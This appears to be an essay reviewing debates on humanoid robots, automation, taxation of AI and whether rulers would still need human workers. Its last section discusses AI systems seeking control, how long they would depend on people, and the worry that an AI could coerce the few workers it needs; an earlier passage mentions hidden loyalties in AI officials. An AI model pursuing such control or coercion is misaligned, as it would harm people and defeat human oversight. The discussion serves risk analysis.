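Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' software. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too, especially the hands, which can't match a human hand's sense of touch or fine control.

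Binder sides with Cotra. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook made of two rigid fingers. These examples show that crude hardware can do skilled work when it is controlled well. But remote-controlled arms were worth their high cost mainly where people couldn't go, so they don't show that a robot can do ordinary work cheaply for years.

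Lee's stronger point is about repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The robot would do $5,040 worth of work a week, so if it broke down weekly and each repair cost $1,000, it would pay for itself in a little over seven weeks. If each weekly repair cost more than $5,040, it would never pay for itself.

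Lee also warns that working technology can spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company making them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs and low profits are part of the reason. But owners of AI chip factories have a stronger incentive to automate because they have much more money at stake.

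### How much automation a ruler needs

A ruler can survive a general strike without automating the whole economy if he can keep himself and his enforcers supplied. In the earlier diesel example, a 60-day stock lasted 600 days once only the enforcers, who used a tenth of the normal amount, could draw on it. Any diesel that machines can produce without workers makes the stock last longer. If they can produce 5% of normal output, he can hold out for 1,200 days, and at 10% he can hold out indefinitely.

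Automation could end a ruler's dependence on people long before machines outperform them, perhaps soon after an industry reaches what Cotra calls adequacy. But the ruler needs several industries to reach it together. A robot farm is no use to him if it runs out of fertiliser or if nobody can repair the power line that charges its tractors. Unless his enforcers are machines, he also needs them to stay loyal while everyone else, including their relatives, goes hungry.

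### Fewer workers at a tighter bottleneck

Before that point, automation would concentrate a ruler's dependence on fewer people, as oil does.

Suppose 10,000 people run a country's power grid, and a complete stoppage would cost the ruler $20 million a day, or $2,000 per worker. If automation leaves 500 people who could cause the same stoppage, the daily loss rises to $40,000 per worker. But the cost of giving every worker an extra $30,000 a year falls from $300 million to $15 million, less than the ruler would lose in a one-day strike. The ruler can keep these workers happy without giving anything to the rest of the population.

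Whether a ruler has to pay workers at all depends on how quickly he could replace them. Cotra describes a possible future in which people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work on an AI's instructions. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, likewise treat AI-directed human labour as the first phase of rapid industrial growth. A worker who only needs to follow instructions is easy to replace, even if the job is essential.

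Experts would be in a much stronger position. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of the world could need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work much of it out by trial and error. If she is right, experts will lose their bargaining power once AI has learned what they know.

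Mass unemployment would weaken both groups. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost other jobs could move into those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A ruler facing a strike could also use the unemployed as strikebreakers.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour points in the same direction. In the earlier example, before labour became scarce, the worker's alternative was worth 0.20 and the level of coercion was 0.50. If automation reduces the alternative to 0.05 and the price of output stays the same, coercion rises to 0.65 and the worker's welfare falls from −0.30 to −0.60. They built the model to study farm labour, so applying it to automation is only an extension, but the result suggests the last essential workers might be captives instead of a well-paid elite.

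These workers have some protection if they live outside the ruler's country. Lee notes that a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't. A foreign ruler can't easily threaten that person or send in his own strikebreakers. But the Chilean worker may not know or care what the ruler does with the copper, so the ruler's dependence may not help his own subjects.

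### What a ruler would still need

A fully automated state would still need land, energy, ore and water. Binder used 2017 data on what 402 American industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, assuming that production methods stayed the same. He found that output could double about once a year, because the economy could build its own workers and reinvest most of what it made. With construction delays, it would still double in under two years.

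Binder thinks the need for minerals would do little to slow this growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without much effect on the economy. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. After switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, the economy would grow more slowly, doubling closer to every two years.

These estimates are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. During that time, builders and machinists would be in great demand. The transition could therefore give some workers more bargaining power before taking it away.

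A ruler who owns land and ore outright doesn't have to bargain with anyone for them, as he would with workers who could strike. His need for them still limits what he can build. But most rulers would depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and the best AI models, at least at first. Governments have already restricted both. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. If a ruler's police used a foreign model over the internet, he could lose access overnight. A copy on his own servers would keep working until the servers failed.

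The ruler would also depend on whoever could change the AI's instructions. Kulveit and colleagues list the attractions of AI officials, who wouldn't take bribes or build a following of their own, but add that someone must control the AI successfully. A hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes would put the ruler at the mercy of the company that built the system. He could hire engineers to look for one, but then he would depend on them. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A ruler who replaces his generals with AI might therefore be exchanging the risk of a military coup for a risk he understands less well.

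### Could rights outlast bargaining power?

People can keep rights after they stop being useful. Pensioners vote in every democracy, and governments pay them although most no longer work. Norway's voters kept control of its oil money. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Property law could also protect people who own shares in AI companies, even if nobody would pay them to work.

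The fact that pensioners keep their rights after they stop working is only partly reassuring. They live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had a population in which almost nobody was economically useful. Their example also offers little reassurance to people who already live under autocrats, since they have few rights to preserve.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain AI even in democracies. Legal rules apply to persons, who can intend things and fear punishment. He argues that an autonomous AI system does neither, so its actions are "a-legal", meaning they don't fit the categories of legal and illegal. He thinks authoritarian governments are just as likely to lose control. His argument seems too strong for now, because the companies that own data centres are legal persons, and a court can fine them or order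 them to switch off their servers. It would be more convincing if an AI system could pay for and move its own computing without an owner.

### Could a government tax AI and share the income?

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain how a government could raise money if work stopped being the main source of income. In their model, capital such as machines and buildings earns a share $\alpha$ of output and labour earns the rest. A tax on labour at rate $\tau_L$ therefore raises

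$$\tau_L(1-\alpha)$$

as a share of output. If labour earns 60% of output, a 30% tax raises 18% of output. If labour's share falls to 10%, the same tax raises 3%, and no rate could raise more than 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then tax spending instead. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate $\tau_C$ is equivalent to taxing both labour income and people's initial wealth at

$$\frac{\tau_C}{1+\tau_C}$$

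A 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing fortunes. The owners of AI companies would pay it when they spent their money.

This tax would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more AI, because little of that output would reach human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals people's discount rate, which measures how much they prefer consuming now to later. Economists often put the discount rate at about 4%. If the capital were worth five times annual output, a 4% tax would raise a fifth of output each year.

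A workable tax isn't enough if the government has no reason to share the money. Drago and Laine also expect countries to compete for AI companies, which would put any country that taxed them heavily at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people live on payments from the state, the state has economic leverage over them, while they no longer have much over it. Such payments could resemble Venezuela's food boxes, which a family could lose by offending an official.

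Korinek and Lockwood also discuss giving people a stake in advance, through either a public investment fund or "universal basic capital", which would spread ownership of AI companies widely. Shares in a person's own name might be harder to take away than a monthly payment, but a government that controls the courts and banks can freeze both.

### Would redundant citizens be dangerous?

A ruler might look after people he doesn't need because he is afraid of them. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people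 remained extremely poor. The two rates cover slightly different ages, but that can't explain such a large gap. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. The ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, he can return to repression once the danger has passed, and AI could help him spot almost any threat early. They add that cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless. Their last two points depend on AI taking over enforcement as well as surveillance, and in Iran in January 2026 the government still needed thousands of people willing to shoot.

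Supporting people could also become very cheap. Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of output. If output doubled four times, providing everyone with today's standard of living would take 5% of it. A ruler might be willing to pay that to avoid riots. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that even in a rich economy, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make food and housing harder to afford. People would also have little say in how much of the 5% they received.

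### AI systems would need people too

Some researchers worry that AI systems might seek control for themselves. Such systems would still need electricity, chips and repairs, so they would depend on people until robots could run the whole supply chain.

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. In an earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence, she explains that they would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and construct buildings. Her rough guess is that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map those people's jobs and track how their number changes.

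Estimates of how long this dependence will last vary enormously, and they measure slightly different things.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI is possible within 5 years and more likely than not within 10 | AI becomes much more capable, companies automate their supply chains quickly, and better software can make existing robot designs useful |
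| Lee | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens | Robots need better hands and must become cheap, durable and easy to repair, and building enough of them takes another 10 to 20 years |
| Binder | Several years after AGI for the economy's overall production to double, with no date for AGI itself | Production methods stay as they were in 2017, and AGI can operate robots |
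| Kokotajlo | A robot economy within months of superintelligence | AI far more capable than people directs the conversion of car factories to make robots |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave his estimate in the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. It is much faster than Binder's, partly because he assumes more capable AI. Car factories use many of the parts a robot needs, but converting them wouldn't by itself provide more chips, copper or electricity.

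Although Cotra and Lee give different dates, both expect AI to be able to direct human workers well before it can do without them. Lee thinks AI could do this a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but that it would still need tens of millions of workers, who he hopes would refuse. Cotra worries more about the point when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI system could then coerce the few people it needed, or find enough who were willing to help.
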